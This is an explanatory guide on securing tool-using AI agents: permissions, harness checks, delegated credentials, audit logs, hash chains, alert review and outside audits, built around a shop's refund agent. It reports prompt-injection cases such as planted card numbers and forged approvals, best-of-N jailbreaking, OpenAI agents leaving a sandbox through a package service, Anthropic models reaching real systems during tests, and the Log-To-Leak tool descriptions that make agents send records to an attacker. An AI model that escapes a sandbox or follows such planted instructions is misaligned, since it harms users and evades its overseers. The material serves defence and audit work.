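A deployer can start by listing the agent's tools according to what they do. After a workshop with about 140 experts, NIST published two ways of sorting them. The first groups tools by function into those for perceiving (such as web search), reasoning (calculators, memory) and acting (logging in, running code, making phone calls). The second is more useful for setting permissions because it sorts tools by how much the agent can change and whether it works in a trusted environment. The table gives NIST's examples.

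| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering questions from retrieved documents | Using one application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Researching a topic on the open web | Using a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

Agents on the right can do more damage by mistake. Agents in the bottom row are easier to hijack because outsiders can write some of the text these agents read.

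Workshop participants also suggested asking whether an action is reversible. A deployer should record this separately, since the "write" columns cover both saving a draft e-mail and sending it.

Read-only tools carry some risk too. A web search sends the query to another company's server, so an agent that has just read a customer's file could leak an account number by searching for it. The risk also depends on where a tool runs. A tool that runs code is fairly safe in a sealed sandbox, but on a computer that holds the company's passwords, it can do almost anything those passwords allow.

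### Setting up a refund agent

Take an online shop whose agent handles refunds. The shop could set its permissions in six steps.

1. List every tool by its effect. Looking up an order is a read, adding a note is a reversible write, and sending money is hard to reverse.
2. Grant only the tools the task needs. This agent needs those three, but not a web browser or a way to change customers' bank details.
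3. Check the arguments of every call. The harness accepts a refund only if the order exists, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and the money goes back to the original card.
4. Issue short-lived credentials tied to a person. The token that allows a refund names the clerk who is using the agent and expires when the conversation ends.
5. Isolate execution. If the agent runs code, it does so in a sandbox with no payment keys and no route to the internet.
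6. Require confirmation for high-impact actions. A person approves every refund above $50.

Most of these measures are ordinary computer security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists much the same defences for agents that use tools.

The shop also limits the agent to 20 unapproved refunds a day. Its greatest possible loss from unapproved refunds is then

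loss = amount per refund × refunds per day × days until someone notices

which is $50 × 20 × 1 = $1,000 if someone checks the refunds every day. The limit holds however badly the agent behaves. If a hijacked agent requests 5,000 refunds, the harness pays 20 and rejects the rest. The shop can therefore decide whether it can afford the agent's mistakes without having to predict how often the agent will make them.

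The harness has to track the total refunded each day, and all copies of the agent have to share that total. If a shop runs ten copies and each has its own counter, a $1,000 daily limit becomes $10,000. Even with a shared counter, the shop could lose $3,000 over a three-day weekend if nobody checks the refunds.

### How one credential removes the limit

The refund tool needs a key to the shop's account with its payment provider. Suppose a developer uses the master key, which can make any payment, and stores it where the agent's code can read it. The agent can then bypass the refund tool and send requests straight to the provider. The harness counts only refunds made through the tool, so the possible loss rises from $1,000 a day to whatever is in the account.

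Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that such checks work only for actions that pass through them, so every other route to the same effect has to be closed. Leaving one open is the kind of mistake the K2 team made with its overbroad GitHub token.

The shop can fix this by keeping the key in the harness, out of the agent's reach. Better still, it can ask the provider for a key that allows only refunds of up to $50, so that the limit still applies if the key leaks. NIST (2026) issued final guidance in September on keeping such tokens away from attackers. It covers how to issue, verify and revoke them, according to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

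Sandboxes can have forgotten routes too, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents used to get out of theirs.

### Why the limits belong in the harness

An instruction such as "never refund more than $50 without approval" is easier to write and helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. Santos-Grueiro tested models on tasks where text from an untrusted source offered them an unauthorised choice, such as a different tool or a false approval. Open-weight models proposed an unauthorised action in 196 of 300 cases without the permission rules in the prompt, and in 67 with them. Hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so in 85 of 400 cases without the rules and in none with them.

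Zero in 400 is a good result, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. An attacker who can send the agent thousands of messages may need only one success. A check in the harness applies the rule the same way every time, regardless of whether the model understood the rule or believed a forged exception.

The check also has to cover more than the format of a call, because a correctly formatted call can still be unauthorised, such as a refund to a thief's card. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the harness made sure that every call had the right fields and data types, but unauthorised actions still went through in all 192 cases.

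### Allow, ask or deny

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built on this principle. For each proposed call, the harness returns "allow", "prompt" (ask a person) or "deny" by applying rules in a fixed order. It first denies anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions. In read-only mode, it then denies every tool that can change something. Next it applies any restrictions for the current run, then the deployer's general rules, then the defaults for the agent's mode. If no rule matches, it prompts a person when the tool's description calls for confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

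Because the run's restrictions come before the general rules, a broad rule that allows e-mail can't override a ban on e-mail for one sensitive job. But the general rules come before the tool's own confirmation requirement, so a careless "allow" rule cancels that requirement. If none of these applies, the default is "allow", so a deployer who adds a payment tool and forgets to mark it for confirmation may let the agent pay without asking.

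A rule in the harness can still depend on the model. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an agent drafts replies to customers, and the harness sends a reply only if its confidence score is at least 0.9. The model supplies that score as an argument, so a hijacked agent can write 0.99. The threshold may catch replies that an agent scores low when it hasn't been hijacked, but rules that protect against an attacker should rest on facts the harness can look up itself, such as the amount of the order.

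Jin and colleagues give no measurements of how many attacks Agentao stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

### Checking where a payment's details came from

Simple rules work well for refunds, because the right card and the maximum amount are already in the shop's records. They work less well for an assistant that does many kinds of jobs, because the same call may be right for one request and wrong for another. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that checks each call against what the user asked for and traces where the call's details came from.

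Suppose a clerk asks an agent to refund order 1182 to the customer's original card, but the customer's message contains a hidden instruction to use another card. The agent follows the instruction and proposes a refund to the other card. PACE handles this tool call in four phases.

1. Propose. The harness freezes the call so that nothing can alter it during the check. It matches each argument to its source, and finds that the amount came from the shop's database and the card number from the message. It also lists the call's effects, here a payment to the new card.
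2. Cut and certify. A path check looks for a route by which untrusted or secret material could reach a harmful effect, and finds one from the message to the payment. An effect check compares the call with a permission that the harness drew up from the clerk's request. That permission covers only the original card, so the call fails.
3. Enforce. The harness refuses the call. In other cases it might change an argument, cap a budget or do a trial run with no real effect.
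4. Finalize. The harness records what happened, so that it can take this into account when it checks the next call.

The permission also sets a purpose, a budget, an expiry time and how far the agent may pass it on. The harness draws up the permission from the user's authenticated request alone, so nothing the agent reads or writes can widen it. A vague request is harder to protect. If an accountant says only "pay this invoice", the payee has to come from the invoice, and the harness needs another source to check the payee against, such as a list of known suppliers.

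### What PACE stops and what it costs

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The table shows results for AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent during office work and similar tasks. CaMeL is an earlier defence that fixes the agent's plan from the user's request. The attack figures are for the most effective type of attack in each case.

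| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

PACE stopped most attacks and reduced the share of work the agents completed by less than three percentage points. It did worst on a version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where attacks on GPT-5.6-luna succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 50.5% without a defence. In another test, an automated attacker that could adapt to the defence tried 30 targets that the user had not authorised. It succeeded on 21 without PACE and on none with it, although with so few targets its true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

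The drawback looks larger in a separate experiment, which tested the Qwen model on 1,167 cases with parts of PACE switched on and off. AgentDyn is another hijacking benchmark.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
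| Full system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The full system halved the work completed on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues point out that these cases are a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, where the loss was under three points. A deployer can't tell which figure is closer to the loss it would see, so it would have to test the harness on its own tasks.

The path check alone is safe but nearly useless, because agents constantly act on things they have read. The tested version of PACE therefore lets the effect check approve some calls that the path check would block. The paper's mathematical guarantees are for a stricter version without these exceptions, so they don't fully apply to the results in the tables. The effect check provided most of the protection, which suggests that a deployer with limited time should start by defining what each request authorises.

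### Authorising the exact action

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), goes further in separating the parts of a tool call. For example, a coding agent might read a test log, possibly written by an attacker, that says `parser.py` failed and a manager has approved the fix. CXI allows the file name into the call once trusted code has confirmed that it is a valid path in the repository. It never accepts the approval from the log, because approval has to come from the company's own records.

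The harness converts each proposed call into a standard form called a manifest and checks the source of every important field. It then works out the call's exact effect, such as which lines of which files would change, and checks whether the policy allows it. It also checks that the agent may make this call now, so that planted text can't trigger endless retries. If everything passes, the harness uses up a one-time permission and carries out the action. Any change to the call after the check makes the manifest invalid.

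In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that ran without authorisation.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| Harness could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| Harness found no authorisation for the effect | 61 |
| Harness ran the action, but it did not complete the task | 35 |

The 61 refusals are 15% of the episodes, which is a rough ceiling on how much legitimate work the authorisation check blocked. The zero means that nothing got past the policy, but it would still be zero if the policy itself had authorised something harmful.

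Writing a good policy takes a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro's policy covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of which needed protection, and had 141 tests. An audit found 18 problems, nine of them severe, including some fields that wrongly accepted free text. Someone has to classify every field of every tool an agent has, which is another reason to give it few tools.

### Acting on someone's behalf

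A permission check also has to take into account whose authority the agent is using. As a shortcut, many companies either let the agent log in as the user, which gives it all of that person's permissions, or give it one powerful account shared by all users. With a shared account, a trainee who isn't allowed to issue a refund can have the agent issue it.

A safer rule is that the agent may do only what all three of these allow:

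allowed = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ what the task needs

An agent can be limited to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take. If a clerk may refund up to $200 and the agent up to $50, the agent can refund up to $50 for the clerk and nothing for a trainee who may not issue refunds. To apply this rule, the payment system has to know who the user is and which agent is acting. Existing standards partly support this. OAuth, for example, lets a person give an application a limited token instead of a password.

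Longer chains of delegation are harder to control. The clerk's agent might hand part of a job to a second agent, which calls a third. Each should receive no more authority than the one before it, and the payment system should still be able to trace the request back to the clerk. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that NIST treats this as an open question.

NIST began a project on these problems with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asks companies how they identify their agents and which standards need to change. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project is considering OAuth and several other existing standards, but for now excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. This exclusion matters to the shop because customers' own agents may soon ask its agent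 for refunds.

In August 2026, after reading the public comments, NIST staff wrote that many of the difficulties were "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". In October they published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government itself has no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents.

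The technical standards are still unsettled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three proposals, two of which were developed independently but share the name AAuth. One of these would extend OAuth, and the other now informs work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The third, AIMS, belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

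Today's systems may not offer the permissions a deployer wants. An OpenID Foundation (2026) group told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than identity systems currently deliver in practice. The shop may want a token that is valid for one refund on one order in the next ten minutes, while its payment provider offers only a general permission to make payments. Until that changes, the shop's own harness has to enforce the narrower limits.

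### Asking for approval less often

Confirmation works only if the person reads the request. If the refund agent makes ten lookups for each of its 20 daily refunds, a clerk who has to approve every call sees 220 prompts a day, almost all of them harmless, and will probably start approving them without reading. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* advises reserving human approval for rare, high-impact steps. With the $50 threshold, the clerk might see three prompts a day and have time to look up each order.

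The harness should write the approval prompt itself, from the call it is about to carry out. If the agent describes the call, a hijacked agent can present a payment to a thief as a routine refund. The approval should also cover only that exact call, as it does in CXI, so that nobody can change the payee afterwards.

Some agents run at night, when nobody is available to approve their requests. For these agents, Jin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which tools the agent gets and stopping the run with a visible error if it needs anything else. Some work will go unfinished as a result, but the alternative is to approve in advance whatever the agent turns out to need.

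### What each measure protects against

The measures differ in how well they handle misuse, hijacking and overstepping. "Misuse" here means a dishonest customer or employee using an agent that somebody else runs.

| Measure | Misuse | Hijacking | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | Narrows what the user can ask for | Narrows what an attacker can do | Leaves fewer ways to exceed the task |
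| Argument checks and spending limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss |
| Short-lived credentials tied to a person | Keep users within their own rights | Make a stolen token useless sooner | Keep the agent from borrowing other people's rights |
| Isolated execution | Little help if an allowed tool is enough | Blocks routes to other systems | Blocks routes to other systems |
| Tracing where details came from | Little help, since the request itself is dishonest | Strong | Some help, if the harness also checks the request |
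| Confirmation | Helps only if someone else approves | Helps if the approver reads the request | Helps if the approver reads the request |

Spending limits are the only measure that works about equally well in all three columns, and they are among the cheapest. But they can't cap some harms, such as the leak of a medical record, so the safety of an agent that handles such records depends more on giving it few tools and no way to send data outside the system.

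Limits are harder to enforce against an employee who can change them. Someone who can both use the refund agent and edit its limits could raise one, pay a friend and lower it again. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend dividing such duties between people and requiring approval for changes.

None of this works against a malicious deployer, who controls the harness and can delete the checks. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tests NeuroSploit, an open-source harness for agents that look for weaknesses in company networks. NeuroSploit blocks attacks on systems outside an approved list, and it does this in its own code, beyond the model's control. Yet dos Santos writes, "An adversary could fork the harness and remove guardrails." The guardrails are meant to keep honest testers from locking people out of their accounts or straying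 onto the wrong network.

dos Santos adds that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can see how the harness uses their models, and so provide a further check. But NeuroSploit works with models from many developers. Someone who runs it with an open-weight model on their own computers has removed that check as well.

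## Keeping and reviewing audit logs

Suppose a clerk uses the shop's agent to send a friend a $45 refund every week. Each refund is for an existing order, goes back to the original card, and is too small to need approval, so the harness allows it. The shop can discover the fraud only by looking at many refunds together. To do that, it needs an audit log, which is a lasting record of who asked an agent for what, what the agent did, and under whose authority.

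Logs also help explain mistakes. Jin and colleagues' list of threats to an agent system includes repudiation, which means that nobody can determine which tool call or decision caused a failure.

### What a record should hold

A conventional log might show only that the refund program paid $80. An agent's log also has to show what the person asked for, because the agent may have done something else. The shop's record of one tool call could look like this.

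| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:22:09 UTC |
| Session and step | Session 5521, step 4 |
| Person | Clerk 207 |
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 3.1, model version of 20 November 2026 |
| Request | "Refund order 1182, the kettle arrived broken" |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund: order 1182, $80, original card |
| Source of the arguments | Order number from the clerk; amount and card from the order database |
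| Permission decision | Allowed under rule 12 of policy version 9, after manager 31 approved it at 14:21:50 |
| Result | Paid, payment reference 90417 |

The source of the arguments helps an investigator tell hijacking from misuse. If the card number came from a customer's message, someone may have hijacked the agent, but if the clerk typed it in, misuse is more likely. The policy version matters because the shop may have changed its rules since the payment.

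*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends linking each tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the permission token it used. An investigator could then find the calls that used a particular token after the agent changed its plan. When one agent hands work to another, the log also needs to identify the calling agent and the task the work came from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format for recording this, which lets an investigator trace a file's deletion back through several agents to the original job.

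The log should include refused calls and failed runs, since a rejected refund to a stranger's card may be the first sign of an attack. Researchers often leave failures out of their results. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents, and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. It also reanalysed published records from a tool-safety project called GAP, and found that 20.6% of the agent responses GAP had certified as safe involved forbidden tool calls, which could not have been detected from the scores alone.

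Full records take up a lot of space and contain sensitive material. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests filling the log mostly with identifiers, labels and hashes, and storing the full text separately. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.

### What each company can see

Three parties have records of the refund: the shop, the model's provider, and the payment company that owns the refund tool.

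| | Model provider | Deployer (the shop) | Tool's owner (the payment company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The shop's account, but usually not the clerk | The clerk | Whoever the credential identifies |
| The request and the model's text | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | Yes | Usually not |
| The tool call | What the model proposed | What the harness allowed and sent | What arrived |
| The result | What the harness told the model | What the tool reported | What really happened to the money |
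| Activity elsewhere | The provider's other customers | None | Other users of the tool |

If a criminal makes small fraudulent refunds at 50 shops, no single shop will see the pattern, but the payment company might. Only the model provider can see that one account is trying hundreds of versions of a harmful request. Only the shop knows that clerk 207 was on holiday when the request came in.

The three need a common reference, such as the payment number, to connect their records. Without one, connecting them can be slow even when everyone wants to cooperate. OpenAI, for example, took days to link its own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

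### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who has taken over an agent may try to edit the audit log if the agent can write to it, just as a dishonest employee may try to edit a log after stealing money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

A common defence is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

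h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash.

In a toy version, each entry is a refund amount, and its hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the amount and dividing by 97. The chain starts at 0. Suppose a thief changes the second refund from $80 to $30.

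| Entry | True amount | True hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 55 |

If the thief changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the second hash will get 5 instead of the stored 55. A thief who can rewrite the whole log can replace the hashes too, so the altered log will look consistent. But if the shop has already given the latest hash, 17, to someone the thief can't influence, that person can detect the change because the altered log ends in 55. A real system uses a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

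The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) links its log entries in a chain of hashes, numbers them so that gaps are visible, and reports the first place where the chain breaks. Operators can copy the latest hash to outside storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes. They need to do this often, because an attacker can still rewrite anything added since the last copy without detection. If they copy the hash every hour, up to an hour of entries is exposed.

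A hash chain can't show that the log is complete, because leaving out an event before it enters the chain doesn't break the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. The hash chain on that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The shop can do a similar check by comparing its log with the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 21 refunds and the log has 20, one refund either bypassed the harness or was left out of the log.

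### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Model providers used to promise some business customers not to keep any of their prompts or outputs. Since 9 June 2026, however, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The covered models are the Mythos-class models, including the Fable models built on them, and any similarly capable models that Anthropic designates later. The rule also applies when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform the data stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

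Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each version may look like an ordinary refused request. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when a classifier checks only one small task at a time, as in the campaign Anthropic detected in 2025.

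The change affects organisations that had arranged zero data retention. Consumer accounts are unaffected because Anthropic already retained their conversations. Some organisations are eligible for an exemption that lets them keep using Fable with zero retention. Participants in the Cyber Verification Program normally have to accept retention, but Anthropic lets those with this exemption use the programme's models for internal work without retention.

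By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. Each time a reviewer opens a conversation, Anthropic records the access in a log that reviewers can't suppress or change. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

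Keeping unflagged conversations for thirty days is enough to catch someone who tries hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, but it is less suitable for slow campaigns. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys was active for about a month, so the provider would have begun deleting the earliest unflagged conversations as the campaign ended. But keeping logs longer would expose more of what honest customers had written.

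### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

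The EU postponed these duties in 2026. For sensitive uses listed in the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, not on how capable its model is. An agent that screens job applicants or prices health insurance would normally count as high-risk. The shop's refund agent almost certainly wouldn't, even if it ran on the most capable model available. A company that builds a hiring agent on a downloaded open-weight model has the same logging duties as one that builds it on a rented closed model.

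These articles don't apply to many agents that could send money or attack a network, and they don't require a hash chain or an outside copy of the latest hash, so a careful deployer will usually want to do more than they require.

### Why most alerts are false

Nobody can read every session, so review usually starts with an automated classifier. Suppose it checks a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore raises 90 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones:

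share of alerts that are real = 90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

Although the classifier labels about 99.5% of sessions correctly, fewer than 2 in 100 alerts involve a malicious session. A person spending ten minutes on each alert would need about 850 hours to review them all. If the company instead automatically suspended the user behind every flagged session, it would interrupt about 55 honest sessions for each malicious one.

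A second check can make the work manageable. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and clears 98% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious sessions | Honest sessions | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After the second check | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |

Reviewers now have about 180 cases to read, but the two checks together have missed 19 malicious sessions.

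Combining sessions from the same account can make review more accurate. Suppose each account has 20 sessions and the 100 malicious sessions come from five accounts. If the company reviews only accounts with at least three flagged sessions, it will almost certainly catch all five. If false alarms are independent, only about seven of the 49,995 honest accounts will reach three by chance. Reviewers would then examine about a dozen accounts, five of them malicious.

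In practice, false alarms aren't independent, since an honest penetration tester may trigger the classifier every day. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts. Even so, the calculation supports Anthropic's argument for keeping requests long enough to analyse them together.

A company can also compare an agent's actions with its usual behaviour and flag unusual arguments, destinations or sequences of tool calls. This might catch the clerk's weekly refunds, because honest customers rarely return something every week.

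### A search through 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, after its models reached real organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and that the search missed some. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts, which had happened in January.

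Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first search failed because it covered too few sources of transcripts, and a better classifier would not have fixed that. Anthropic discovered in August what had happened in January, which shows the value of keeping records for longer than a month. These were the company's own test records, which raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations. Claude may share blind spots with the other Claude models it reviews, so having people or another company's model check a sample would make the result more convincing.

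### Checking a trace against rules

Some reviews don't need a model's judgement. If company policy requires an agent to look up an order before refunding it, a program can check the log for whether the lookup call came before the refund call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing such rules.

AgentLTL treats a run as an ordered list of tool calls, each with its name, arguments and result. Its rules use temporal logic, a way of making exact statements about order in time. For example,

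G(refund → F note)

means that at every point in the run (G), if the agent issues a refund, then it adds a note at that point or later (F). Rules can also refer to particular values. One could require that every order number in the agent's final report appeared in a tool's output, which would catch an invented order.

The program then calculates a compliance score:

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

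Suppose the shop has three rules with weight 3: look up the order first, never refund more than the customer paid, and get approval above $50. A fourth rule, to add a note afterwards, has weight 1. An agent that forgets the note scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An agent that skips the approval still scores 0.7, even though it may have sent thousands of dollars to a thief. Reviewers should look at which rules an agent broke as well as its total score.

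The same rules can be applied before a call or after a run. The harness can block a refund if no lookup has come before it. It can't enforce the note rule this way, because the agent could still add the note at any point before the run ends. Checking in advance can be fast. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for one scanner, although a check that needs another model call would be slower.

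Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial workflows. In one setting, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it with the same arguments. This improved compliance in five of the seven models. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations and gave the worst results for four models, which lost the chance to correct themselves. The lenient setting helps with honest mistakes, but the shop shouldn't use it for payments, because a hijacked agent could get a blocked payment through by repeating the call.

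The score can also serve as a training reward. After GRPO training with a reward based mainly on compliance, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on workflows outside the training set. Unlike an outcome reward, this one is lower when an agent breaks the rules on the way to the right result. But it covers only the rules somebody thought to write. It also would not detect the clerk's fraud, because each refund followed the procedure.

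### After a reviewer confirms misuse

After suspending the account, the company should revoke its credentials and preserve the relevant records, which it might otherwise delete on schedule. The reviewer can then search other accounts for the same card, network address or pattern of calls, since criminals often have more than one account.

The company may also have to tell others about the attack. The shop should warn its payment company, which may be able to stop the transfer, and the model provider, which can look for the same attacker among its other customers. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after discovering a leak of personal data to notify the authorities, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without a good log, the company may not know in time whose data the agent exposed.

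### Bringing in outside auditors

A company that reviews its own logs can overlook problems or have a motive to play them down. AI companies have therefore begun to let outsiders examine their safety work. So far, these outsiders have looked mainly at whether models misbehave on their own, not whether people misuse them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published one such review on 20 October 2026. It concerned part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

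The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They were less impressed by the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

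By then Anthropic had arranged deeper access for later work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to leave out certain sensitive information.

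Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

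OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules. The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Company | Access | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review of 20 October | Anthropic | The internal risk report | The company's argument about misalignment |
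| METR, embedded team | Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models undermine attempts to align or control them |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | How well internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

The details of the last two projects come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither is designed to measure how many fraudsters or hackers OpenAI catches, so a good result from either would be weak evidence about misuse.

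In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them access like an employee's. Limiting assessors' scope makes it easier for a company to steer them away from a problem, even unintentionally. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which suggests that broad requests from outsiders can reveal things a company didn't know to look for.

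Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly audit AI companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify or disprove. Claims about logs could be much more precise, and an auditor could test them without a settled theory of what advanced AI might do. The auditor could check whether a company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and whether the reviewers' log records every time someone opens a conversation. The auditor could also plant test attacks among ordinary sessions and measure how many the company detects.

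### What logs can't do

A log doesn't stop anything by itself. The agents that stole login tokens for suspected members of ShinyHunters finished in about 34 hours, so a weekly review would have found the theft after it was over. Fast or irreversible actions need limits in the harness and alerts that arrive within minutes.

Logs also help least against the people most determined to misuse a model, who can run an open-weight model without logging. Investigators then depend on records from the victims and the services the agent contacted.

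An audit log also creates a new risk, because it gathers sensitive material in one place. A thief who steals the shop's full log might get customers' names, complaints and payment details. Lyngkhoi and colleagues' AgentTune, for example, logs personal details from bank checks without redacting them.

Attackers can even use logging as a pretext for collecting data. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard under which each tool comes with a written description for the model to read. The researchers acted as the owner of a malicious tool, who normally can't see the user's request or the responses from other companies' tools. They used the tool's description, which its owner writes, to tell the agent to record each finished job with a logging tool that they controlled.

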